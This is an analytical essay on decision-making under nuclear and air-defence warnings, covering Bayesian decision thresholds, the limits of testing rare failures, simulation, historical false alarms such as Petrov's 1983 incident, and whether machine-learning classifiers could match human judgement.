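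Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the errors in each piece of evidence are independent. If two sensors each raise a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 windows and their errors are independent, they will both do so in 1 of 100 million. If they share a fault, the joint rate can be as high as 1 in 10,000, in which case the second sensor adds no evidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends assuming that worst case unless there is evidence of independence.

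Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe Chinese research on using machine learning to combine satellite and radar measurements into a single verdict. Combining them reduces random noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the verdict may not be able to tell whether two physically different sensors agreed or one strong signal outweighed the other. Richter and Tom suggest that having a separate algorithm assess the data from each type of sensor would be a sign that the sensors still serve as a check on each other.

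### How sure is sure enough

Bayes' rule gives a probability, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Let $p$ be the probability of attack, $C_F$ the cost of acting when there is no attack, and $C_M$ the cost of failing to act when there is one. Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, because it is a mistake only if there is no attack. Holding back has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Acting is the cheaper choice when

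$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of attack above which one should act.

Suppose a government deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles rates the harm of a mistaken launch at 100 and the harm of failing to launch under a real attack at 5, perhaps because its submarines would survive and could retaliate later. It launches only if the chance of attack is above 100 divided by 105, or about 95 per cent. Another government fears losing its whole arsenal and rates the two harms equally, so its threshold is 50 per cent. If both put the chance of attack at 91 per cent, the first waits and the second launches.

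Real militaries also seem to differ in which errors they worry about. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American military analysts.

In this arithmetic, restraint means requiring a high probability of attack before acting. Each action has its own threshold, so an officer can reasonably be restrained about one and quick to take another. Starting the engines of bombers does little harm if the alarm is false. If that harm is a thousandth of the loss from leaving the bombers on the ground during an attack, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and even an alert in calm times, with a 1 per cent chance of being real, is enough to justify starting them. This is the best defence of the American standing order in 1980 to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. But the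 other side may detect the alert and respond to it, and the order did not account for that added harm.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. In the crisis example, the radar result will either lower the chance of attack to 33 per cent or raise it to 99.99 per cent. In either case both governments would make the same choice, so waiting ten more minutes would settle their disagreement without either changing its values. Barrett and colleagues estimated the benefit of extra time by modelling false alarms in the United States and Russia. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a mistaken nuclear launch fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. The absolute figures are very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent before any such move,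 but it is believable that the move would reduce the risk.

### Prediction and judgement

Economists who study AI have a vocabulary for these two halves of the decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use "prediction" for filling in missing information from available data, and "judgement" for specifying payoffs, meaning how good or bad each outcome would be. In the example, the 91 per cent is a prediction, and the costs of 100 and 5 are a judgement. (In everyday speech, and elsewhere in this discussion of warning officers, "judgement" covers both.)

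They argue that AI makes human judgement more important. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more bread and so want more butter. Likewise, as machines make prediction cheaper, organisations will make more predictions, and somebody will have to decide what matters in each case. Their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), adds that good data also become more valuable, and that both good data and clear judgement may be lacking in war.

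The worked example can test the argument for a single alert. Costs affect the decision only when the probability of attack falls between the thresholds that reasonable people might hold, here 50 and 95 per cent. If the detector were a thousand times less prone to false alarms, the chance of attack after an alert in the crisis would be 99.99 per cent, and the disagreement about costs would no longer matter. In calm times, the same improvement would raise that chance from 1 per cent, at which neither government would launch, to 91 per cent, at which they would disagree. Better prediction would therefore make judgement less important in the crisis and more important in calm times. Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that judgement doesn't disappear, but whether its importance grows depends on the case.

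Their conclusion also concerns human judgement in general, not specifically that of the officer on duty. They accept that if people can define in advance when to take each action, one act of judgement can govern many cases, and decisions will tend to move to the top of the organisation. Judgement could then matter more than ever, while the officer on duty has no chance to use it. The essay is an economic argument rather than an experiment, and it assumes that recent progress in AI consists of better prediction. Language models can now draft plans and argue about trade-offs, so a machine could propose the payoffs too, although somebody with authority would still have to adopt them.

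Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects the line between machines that analyse data and humans who decide to blur in practice, especially under pressure. (The OODA loop, for "observe, orient, decide, act", is a military model of decision-making.) Missile warning already gives this view some support. An engineer who sets a detector's sensitivity trades false alarms against misses, and so makes a judgement about how bad each error would be, even if the setting looks purely technical. So does whoever decides how strong the evidence must be for a "high confidence" rating. A system that gives the officer a likelihood ratio keeps analysis and decision separate, whereas one that gives only "attack" or "no attack" has combined them before the officer sees anything.

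### Could the values be set in advance?

A government could write $C_F$ and $C_M$ into software. The advantage is that people could choose the numbers calmly, with time to argue and consult, and nobody would have to weigh catastrophic outcomes during an alarm. The standing order of 1980 did roughly the same thing in words.

Somebody would first have to state the costs, and governments rarely do. For their study of Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the papers of senior American officials for how they weighed an unexpected Japanese strike against the trouble of sending the fleet to sea. They found no such comparison and had to choose the numbers themselves. They set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from an unwarned strike on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, which implies a threshold of about 1 in 100,000. Their model then issued a warning on 2 December,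 five days before the attack, when the estimated probability was still too small to see on their graph. Manila was a far more likely target throughout, but a strike there would have caused a smaller loss. The model illustrates well how costs can outweigh probabilities, but it isn't good evidence that such a system would have worked in 1941, because the people choosing its costs already knew that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor.

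One estimate of each harm would not be enough either, because the harm from waiting depends on how many missiles are coming, what they would hit, who fired them and whether the country's own submarines are safe. A designer would need a rule for each combination, including those nobody has thought of. Goldfarb and Lindsay's essay uses medicine to show the difficulty. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, which a developer could specify in advance, but treatment for diabetes or depression varies so much between patients that a doctor has to decide each time.

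The threshold would also be useless without trustworthy probabilities. When the system gives a 95 per cent chance of attack, an attack should be under way in 95 of 100 such cases, but nobody has such cases to check. The base rate would have to be revised constantly as political events changed it, so a person would have to keep supplying it or trust the machine to estimate it from the news. An enemy who learned the rules could exploit them, for example by launching only five missiles at first if the software treated small numbers as a sign of a fault.

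Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgement is well defined. Machines have the advantage where both are true, as in logistics, while people have it where data are sparse and the judgement is difficult, as in strategy. Deciding in advance how to weigh the consequences of a nuclear alert would make the judgement well defined, but data would still be scarce. Missile warning would then move into the category they call "automation risk", where a machine has a clear goal but acts on poor predictions.

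### What a clean record proves

In calm times, an alert from the hypothetical detector would be as likely to be real as false only if its false-alarm rate were as low as the base rate, one in a million windows. If a manufacturer claimed to have achieved that, the obvious test would be to run the detector and count false alarms.

If the true rate of false alarms is $p$ per window, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent windows is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below a given figure, testers need a run long enough that a system with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. Setting $e^{-np} = 0.05$ gives $np \approx 3$, so the upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this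 "rule of three" to surgeons reporting no deaths after new operations.

Showing that a false-alarm rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million windows without a false alarm, or 57 years. A single false alarm would lengthen the test.

The problem is worse because the observation windows are not independent. If a certain kind of glare occurs only at one time of year, a decade of observation contains half a million windows but only ten seasons in which the glare could appear. A software update also weakens the old record, because the new version may have faults that the old one lacked.

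Engineers met this difficulty long ago in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it could be expected to fail once would take more than a million years, and testing ten copies at once would still take over 100,000. Faster testing helps if a system receives few inputs and processes each one quickly. A warning system could run through recorded sensor data much faster than real time, but satellites record new data only in real time.

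*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies odds and likelihood ratios to safety tests of AI models. The rarer the failure, the less a clean result proves. For the detector, a year without a false alarm would lower the odds that its rate is two in a million rather than one in a million by only 5 per cent. Kaur recommends harder tests instead of longer ones. A single pass on a test that a bad system fails nine times in ten and a good one fails one time in ten gives as much evidence as thousands of routine trials. Engineers could test a warning system with glare, faulty chips and stray training data. They would learn a great deal about its resistance to those problems but less about its overall false-alarm rate, which also depends on faults nobody has thought of.

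Barrett and colleagues faced the same limit when they estimated how often a false alarm would reach the President. No threat assessment conference had led to the top-level one, so they started by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then updated on that record. After ten harmless conferences, this method still gives an average estimate of one in twelve that the next will lead to the top-level conference. Fewer false alarms leave the estimate higher because there is less evidence that the system can reject them. Barrett and colleagues accept that their starting assumption probably overstates some of the risks.

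The rate of missed attacks is even harder to establish. *R-BED* gives 299 as the number of trials without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. Showing that the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks would therefore take about 300 attacks, all of them detected, and test launches can supply that many rocket plumes but no real attacks.

### What simulated data can add

Simulation can fill part of the gap. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that engineers can stage rare and dangerous situations in a simulator and replay them on demand. They could simulate an infrared satellite's view of millions of launches, varying the clouds and the sun angle. Real test launches provide measurements to check the results against, so engineers could establish how often the detector misses an ordinary plume and find many faults before the system entered service.

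The survey also warns that the data used to build a simulator can't then show that it is accurate, so engineers must keep some real data back for testing. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell from a simulator's output alone whether training on it will make a system better at the real task. Engineers can get real data on rocket plumes but not on an enemy's opening move in a nuclear war, so 3 million simulated windows would show a low error rate only in the simulated world.

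Designers must also choose how far their simulations should depart from past events. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, describes a tension between realism and diversity. Simulations that stay close to past events may miss surprising cases, while more varied ones may include cases that could not happen. Because designers have no real attacks for comparison, they must rely on theory to judge whether a surprising simulated attack is possible.

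Missile defence has had a milder form of this problem, even though its engineers can launch real targets. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that defence intelligence agencies had not validated the models of enemy missiles that the Missile Defense Agency used to test its weapons, so flaws or bias in the models might go unnoticed. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still listed a need for accredited simulations with well-understood limitations in its fiscal 2025 report.

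Simulated attacks cannot supply a base rate either, because the designer decides how many to include. Suppose the designer puts an attack in half of the training windows to give the system plenty of examples. A system that learned those proportions would treat an alert from the invented detector as a 99.99 per cent chance of attack, even in calm times, when the right figure is 1 per cent. Engineers can correct for this by replacing the artificial odds with the real ones, but they have to get the real odds from outside the simulation.

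## Nuclear false alarms and the people who doubted them

False alarms show how people behave when a warning system reports a nuclear attack and they believe it may be real. Simulations cannot show this, and few serious false alarms are on public record. The most famous began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States.

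### How sunlight produced five missiles

The Soviet Union already had a ring of ground radars, but they could detect warheads only once they rose over the horizon, which gave the leadership at most 15 minutes of warning. The military hoped to extend that to about 30 minutes with a set of satellites called Oko ("eye"), which detected the infrared light from a missile's exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how the design worked and why it probably failed that night.

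Nine satellites in long, narrow orbits took turns watching the American missile fields. From almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, the satellite on duty viewed the fields at the edge of the Earth's disc. The designers chose this shallow angle because infrared sensors also pick up sunlight reflected from the ground and clouds, and the long path through the air absorbs most of that light. A missile above the thick air should then stand out clearly.

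Near the autumn equinox, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields. When the siren sounded, a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed straight at the sun. Forden and colleagues think there were high clouds over the base. Such clouds lie above much of the air that would normally absorb the sunlight. At that angle, they would also have reflected it instead of scattering it, as a wet road does when the sun is low. As one cloud after another reflected the sunlight, the computer counted more launches, up to a total of five.

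This is an inference from the positions of the satellite and the sun, not an official finding, but a later Soviet change supports it. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, to view the missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of which would be free of reflections.

### What Petrov saw and what he reported

In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalls a howling siren and a big red screen reading "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for three more, and the text changed from "launch" to "missile strike". According to Chatham House, a London research institute, he checked the readings from other Oko satellites and they matched. Bad weather prevented a visual check. Another group of specialists who watched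 the American missile forces told him they had registered nothing, but they were only a support service, and protocol required him to decide from the computer readouts.

He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

Accounts differ even on this call. The BBC article also states he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. The accounts are consistent if he reported a fault instead of an attack, as he describes in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

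Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat because they would otherwise have had to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

### His reasons

Most of the reasons Petrov gave for doubting the alert concern the equipment. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer reported it, and he doubted that an alert could pass them all so cleanly under those conditions. He had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he trusted the ground radars more than the satellites. Chatham House cites historians who count twelve Oko satellites that had already failed. Petrov's doubts depended on experience that another officer might have lacked. He was covering for a sick colleague, and he said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education.

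Petrov's weakest reason for judging the alarm false was that radar had detected no missiles. He seems to have decided within minutes, before radar could have detected missiles from Montana. The lack of radar detections became informative only later, while he was waiting.

Petrov also relied on context. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, or launch them all from one base. How far the small number should have lowered his estimate of the chance of an attack depends on how likely one thinks a small first strike is. The political context made an attack seem more likely. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, and Soviet intelligence had been searching for signs of a surprise American attack since 1981. Petrov gave more weight to his theory of how a nuclear war would begin than to these events.

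Cue recognition contributed little. Petrov did not recognise the signal as sunlight on clouds, and by his own account he was judging the computer's alert, not the infrared image. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes him saying he had a funny feeling in his gut. If that was recognition, it resembled that of Klein's firefighter, who sensed that the heat and the noise of a fire didn't belong together but could not have named the cause. For someone who knew the computer well, an alert that looked too good may have been a similar mismatch.

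It is hard to say whether Petrov showed restraint. In a film about the incident, his character says he did not want to be responsible for a nuclear war. The real Petrov told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about starting a third world war and had to decide how reliable the computer was. But he also said that his confidence was "only 50/50", and he still reported a malfunction. That makes sense if he thought wrongly reporting an attack would be worse than wrongly reporting a malfunction, which would be restraint whether or not he thought of it that way.

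Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent. If an officer dismissed every alert with those odds, and the estimate was right, half of the alerts he dismissed would be real attacks. Petrov may not have meant the figure literally, since he gave it about thirty years later. His other explanations also come from interviews long after the event, and Chatham House suggests that he may have settled on an interpretation before he was aware of choosing one. If so, he may have thought of some of his reasons afterwards.

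### What depended on his call

In the popular version, Petrov kept a computer's false alarm from starting a nuclear war. The BBC article describes retaliation as Soviet protocol and almost certain in the climate of 1983. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who specialised in nuclear forces, disagreed in the Los Angeles Times article, saying the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation in any case.

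Podvig thinks Petrov made a good decision under stress but doubts that it prevented a war. At least three more levels of command had to assess the alarm, and he is certain that someone would have recognised it as false. Even if nobody had, the General Staff would at most have issued the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

It is also unclear whether Petrov could have stopped the alert. Forden and colleagues think the computer may have already sent the warnings to the General Staff, because Petrov's account suggests officers there were calling him for more information. Podvig thinks the system forwarded such alarms automatically. If so, Petrov had the authority to contradict the alert but not to withhold it.

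Podvig's reading is more convincing than the popular one because it rests on how the Soviet command system worked. Petrov's judgment still had value. Podvig says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and Petrov did not know either. A confirmation would have reached leaders who already feared a surprise attack and given them one less reason to doubt the computer.

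### Moonrise, test data, a chip and a research rocket

In other false alarms, people usually had better grounds for doubt than Petrov did.

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar reported dozens of missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. NORAD called Greenland to have someone check the equipment, and Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* attributes the false alarm to echoes from the rising moon, which the radar's designers had not considered. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that people quickly realized the report was false, but does not give a time.

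The alarm of 3 October 1979 is less well known, but it resembles Petrov's more closely. One of three radars on the American west coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, was on the conference call. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought in the Defense Secretary and the national security adviser. The officer considered doing so but held off, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

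Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. According to the National Security Archive, the warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. The Archive says the data came from test software and that nobody could explain or reproduce how it reached the live display, though people often blame a training tape loaded by mistake.

 

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979, to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but radars that were working normally showed none, and satellites detected no launches. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction within 60 seconds. Brown wrote that they had conclusively ruled out an attack in under six minutes.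 The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without Carter aboard.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, believed the warning, according to Robert Gates, who later became Defense Secretary and heard the story from him. Odom woke Brzezinski with a report of 250 missiles, then called back with a report of 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. In this second-hand account, Brzezinski learned from other sensor data that the alarm was false, rather than doubting it himself.

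The faulty chip of June 1980 produced stranger displays. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes and then also showed 200. According to Brown's report to Carter, published by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. All the command posts disbelieved the data within minutes, but the alert lasted 33 minutes.

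Part of the delay came from the design. NORAD told the other posts that its sensors had detected nothing, but it could not see what its own equipment was sending them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* also attributes the delay to procedures. The Pentagon's duty officer escalated the call to a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. Three days later, while engineers were running the same equipment to reproduce the fault, the false warnings returned and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD formally rejected that alarm after three and a half minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to stand down.

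Brown praised a design that let human judgement override computer mistakes. But in both American cases, much of that judgement consisted of comparing a processed display with the sensor data behind it, which software can also do. Hart and Goldwater record that after June 1980 NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data used to produce it.

On 25 January 1995 a properly working Russian radar detected a real rocket that resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia five weeks earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts of what followed. Officers at the warning station said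 they had quickly seen that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and posed no danger. In most accounts this took minutes, and in one about half an hour.

President Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. He thinks the alarm probably got no further than the command centre of the early-warning forces, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. But Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning automatically activated the system up to Yeltsin's briefcase, and that the alert ended within minutes. Very few official documents are available to settle the matter.

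### A rule that would have matched Petrov

Suppose Soviet engineers had programmed the computer to wait for radar confirmation before reporting an attack if the satellites showed only a few missiles. On 26 September 1983, this rule would have produced the same result as Petrov did, without a gut feeling.

People could have thought of such a rule in advance. American designers had long considered it fundamental to cross-check satellites and radars, and the duty officer of October 1979 acted on a similar principle, against his procedures. That same autumn, Odom argued against launching missiles on electronic warning alone because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019).

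But the Soviet military had a strong reason not to write that rule. Oko was built to give about 15 minutes more warning than the radars, and the rule would give up that time whenever the salvo was small. The protocol Petrov worked under instead required officers to rely on the computer. Such rules are easier to write after an alarm has shown the need for them. Strategic Air Command, for example, did not tell its duty officers to compare their two sources of data until after the false alarm of June 1980.

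The rule would also work badly in some real attacks. In 1995 Russian officers feared that a single missile would explode at high altitude and blind their radars before the main attack. A crew following the rule would wait for confirmation from the radars that this missile was about to disable. A few missiles aimed at the leadership would also count as a small salvo, and Chatham House notes that a limited American first strike was not out of the question in 1983. Petrov could have made the same mistakes, because he made the same assumption about small salvos.

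For most small attacks, the rule would delay the alert rather than suppress it. The delay matters little if a government intends to wait for nuclear explosions anyway, as Podvig believes the Soviet Union did. A government that plans to launch before the first warhead lands would lose about half of its time.

The rule also does badly on the other alarms. A broader one, which holds any alert until a different kind of sensor confirms it, does better:

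| Alarm | Hold a small salvo until radar confirms it | Hold any alert until a different kind of sensor confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | No help: the alert came from a radar and showed dozens of missiles | Holds it, but would hold a real attack too, as no warning satellites were in service |
| Falling rocket body, October 1979 | No help: the alert came from a radar | Probably holds it, as there was no launch for a satellite to detect |
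| Test data, November 1979 | No help: too many missiles | Holds it |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Holds it for 18 seconds, until the count reaches 200 | Holds it |
| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Holds it | Holds it |
| Research rocket, 1995 | No help: the alert came from a radar | May let it through, as the rocket was real |

The broader rule works when the fault is in one sensor or in the computers. It would have failed in 1983 if a second satellite had counted as confirmation, because the other Oko readings reportedly agreed with the first. The rule also can't be used to distinguish a harmless rocket from a hostile one. In 1995, that required knowing where the rocket was going, and the Norwegian letter would have settled the question immediately.

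### Why a machine might have agreed with the satellite

Oko was already highly automated. Its designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals, and the false launches passed every check they had written. A system that learned from examples instead of following fixed checks might have made the same mistake if it had only Oko's data.

Such a system would have learned to classify a sudden bright infrared source over a missile field as a launch. It would have had little chance to learn about mirror-like reflections, because Oko was new and the sun lined up with the missile fields only around the equinox. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. The reflection resembled the launches in the training data more than it resembled ordinary background light, so the system could have confidently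 misclassified it as a launch.

An AI system would not necessarily have failed. A rising missile moves differently from a reflection off a cloud, so a system that tracked each source over time might have told them apart. Engineers could have simulated the reflections if they had thought of them. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of recorded natural phenomena to use in designing its next warning system. A machine trained on those records could well recognise the glare that Petrov did not.

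Petrov had an advantage in 1983 because he knew things the satellite data did not contain, including how recently the system had entered service, how it behaved when it went wrong and how his superiors expected a war to start. Designers could give a machine some of this information, such as radar data and a record of past faults, but they would have to realise beforehand that it mattered.

### The alarms that become famous

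These incidents prove that human judgement sometimes works, and they show how. People often cite them as proof that it works reliably, but six alarms are too few to establish that. Even if crews had handled all six correctly and nobody had hand-picked the cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Writers selected which alarms to include in histories of near misses. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, and hardly any of these appear in those histories. Some alarms went unrecorded, because before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers, although its staff thought such errors happened two or three times a year. On 28 May 1980, for instance, one command post's screen showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000 for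 about six seconds. Crews dismissed the numbers as a random failure, and the public did not learn of the incident for decades.

The known cases are also selected by how they ended, because if a crew had believed a false alarm and its government had launched, there might be nobody left to write the history. Human judgment looks worse in cases where the world could survive a mistake. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and people made the decisions at every step.

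A badly informed decision can also turn out well. In November 1983, Soviet forces raised their alert level during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. Chatham House quotes an official review that attributed his advice to "instinct, not informed guidance". Perroots later learned how far the Soviet preparations had gone, and wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known. Historians credit him with calming the crisis, but he may have advised restraint because he lacked information.

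None of the six alarms involved a real attack, so we cannot tell from them whether a crew was skilled or would have disbelieved any alert. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater agreed that the controllers had handled false data well, but asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with similar stray data. After two false alarms in four days, it is unclear whether anyone at Strategic Air Command would have believed a third alert.

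## Air-defence engagements decided in seconds

Air-defence crews on warships and at missile batteries face much the same question as nuclear warning officers, often with less time. But they meet real attacks as well as false alarms, and investigators can usually identify the contact afterwards from wreckage, survivors or recorded radar data. A crew that disbelieves every alert will eventually lose its ship, so habitual disbelief is harder to mistake for skill than it is in nuclear warning.

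In air defence, a mistaken shot kills the people in one aircraft, while failing to fire at a real attacker may kill the people making the decision. An officer can reasonably open fire at a probability of attack far too low to justify launching nuclear weapons. Air defence is therefore better evidence about recognising an attack than about restraint.

| Engagement | What was approaching | What the crew or system took it for | Result |
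|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, May 1987 | Iraqi fighter with anti-ship missiles | An aircraft that would fly past | 37 sailors died |
| USS Vincennes, July 1988 | Iranian airliner | Iranian F-14 fighter | About 290 people died |
| HMS Gloucester, February 1991 | Iraqi anti-ship missile | Anti-ship missile | The ship shot it down |
| US Patriot battery, March 2003 | British Tornado | Missile that homes in on radars | Two airmen died |
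| US Patriot battery, April 2003 | US Navy F/A-18 | Ballistic missile | The pilot died |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | US Navy F/A-18 | Houthi anti-ship missile | The crew survived |
| Kuwaiti air defences, March 2026 | Three US F-15Es | Not public | All six aircrew survived |
| US aircraft, December 2026 | US F-16 | Not public | The pilot survived |

### The cue on HMS Gloucester

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was protecting the American battleship Missouri off Kuwait. Gloucester's radar detected something 21 miles to the west, moving fast away from the coast. According to the official despatch in The Gazette, the operations room team took less than a minute to judge that it was a Silkworm anti-ship missile and fired two missiles that destroyed it. A history of the ship by Hampshire Prints, a print seller, gives the time as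 89 seconds.

The contact could easily have been an American bomber. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, explains that American A-6s had been returning over the same stretch of coast, often with their identifying transponders switched off. On radar, an A-6 looks about as large as a Silkworm missile and flies about as fast. Height could distinguish them, since the missile flew at about 1,000 feet and the bombers at 2,000 or 3,000, but the radar that Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was watching gave only distance and direction. Riley, who was in charge of the ship's air defence, said he believed within about five seconds that he was looking at a missile. He waited for a second radar to measure its height before he fired.

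Riley thought he had seen the contact accelerate as it left the coast, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein's reconstruction attributes the impression to where the contact first appeared on radar. Echoes from the ground hid anything flying low near the shore. A bomber at 3,000 feet emerged from this clutter close to the coastline, while a missile at 1,000 feet stayed hidden until it was farther out to sea. Riley had watched many bombers appear near the coast, so a contact that first appeared farther out looked as if it had been moving very fast. If Klein is right, Riley had picked up the missile's low height before any instrument measured it, and had mistaken it for speed.

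A classifier could probably have learned this cue from the same data. The distance from the shore at which a contact first appears is a number, and a few weeks of recordings would show what was normal for returning bombers. The recordings would have been a better source than Riley's own account, because a programmer who asked him for his rule would have written software to look for an acceleration that never happened.

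The system would have faced two practical obstacles. Tracking software often waits for several detections before it starts a track, and a designer who saw no use for the earliest ones might have discarded the data that mattered. The system would also have had many examples of bombers to learn from but few or none of Silkworms. It could have flagged the contact as unusual without being able to identify it. A battle-damaged A-6 returning at 1,000 feet would have looked just as unusual, and Riley might well have misidentified it too, even with the height radar.

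Klein's explanation fits the facts, but he worked it out afterwards, for a single event, and nobody can now check which cue Riley used. Showing officers recorded tracks that differ only in where they first appear would at least test whether people can notice the difference. Hampshire Prints credits the crew's speed partly to the ship's four years of intermittent work in the Gulf. That is less convincing, because crews change and Riley needed recent practice with A-6s.

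In the US Navy's short account, Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, decoys confused the missile and it crossed close behind the Missouri before the Gloucester shot it down. This complicates the popular version, in which Riley's intuition saved the battleship, though he still identified the missile correctly. According to RallyPoint's *Missile attack on battleship USS Missouri*, a post on a website for military personnel, an automatic anti-missile gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, reportedly fired at the Missouri's decoys instead of the missile.

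### The attack that the Stark's crew watched

The crew of the American frigate USS Stark had much more time but did not use it. On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter hit the ship with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an American radar aircraft had warned the ship about the fighter more than an hour earlier.

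Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the navy's inquiry, and the US Navy (2018) supplied a censored copy in answer to a freedom-of-information request. Sharp reconstructed the evening minute by minute:

- **20:15.** The captain tells the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence, to keep a close eye on the aircraft.
- **21:02.** A radar operator reports that the fighter will pass within four nautical miles.
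- **21:03.** The operator asks to radio a standard warning. The tactical action officer answers, "No, wait".
- **21:05.** The fighter turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away. Nobody notices.
- **21:07.** The fighter launches its first missile. A lookout sees a bright light and takes it for something on the surface. The tactical action officer notices the turn.
- **21:08.** The fighter launches its second missile, and the crew radios two warnings.
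- **21:09.** Both missiles hit.

The crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy. Sharp found that the officers had assumed the fighter would pass at a distance of at least 11 nautical miles, and had prepared to collect data for the form they would have to submit afterwards. The tactical action officer gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an attack, even though the aircraft could carry missiles with a range of 38 nautical miles. Nobody was operating the weapons control console. When an officer went to take over the console in the last two minutes, he first had to ask the ship's second-in-command, who had come in on routine business, to get out of the chair.

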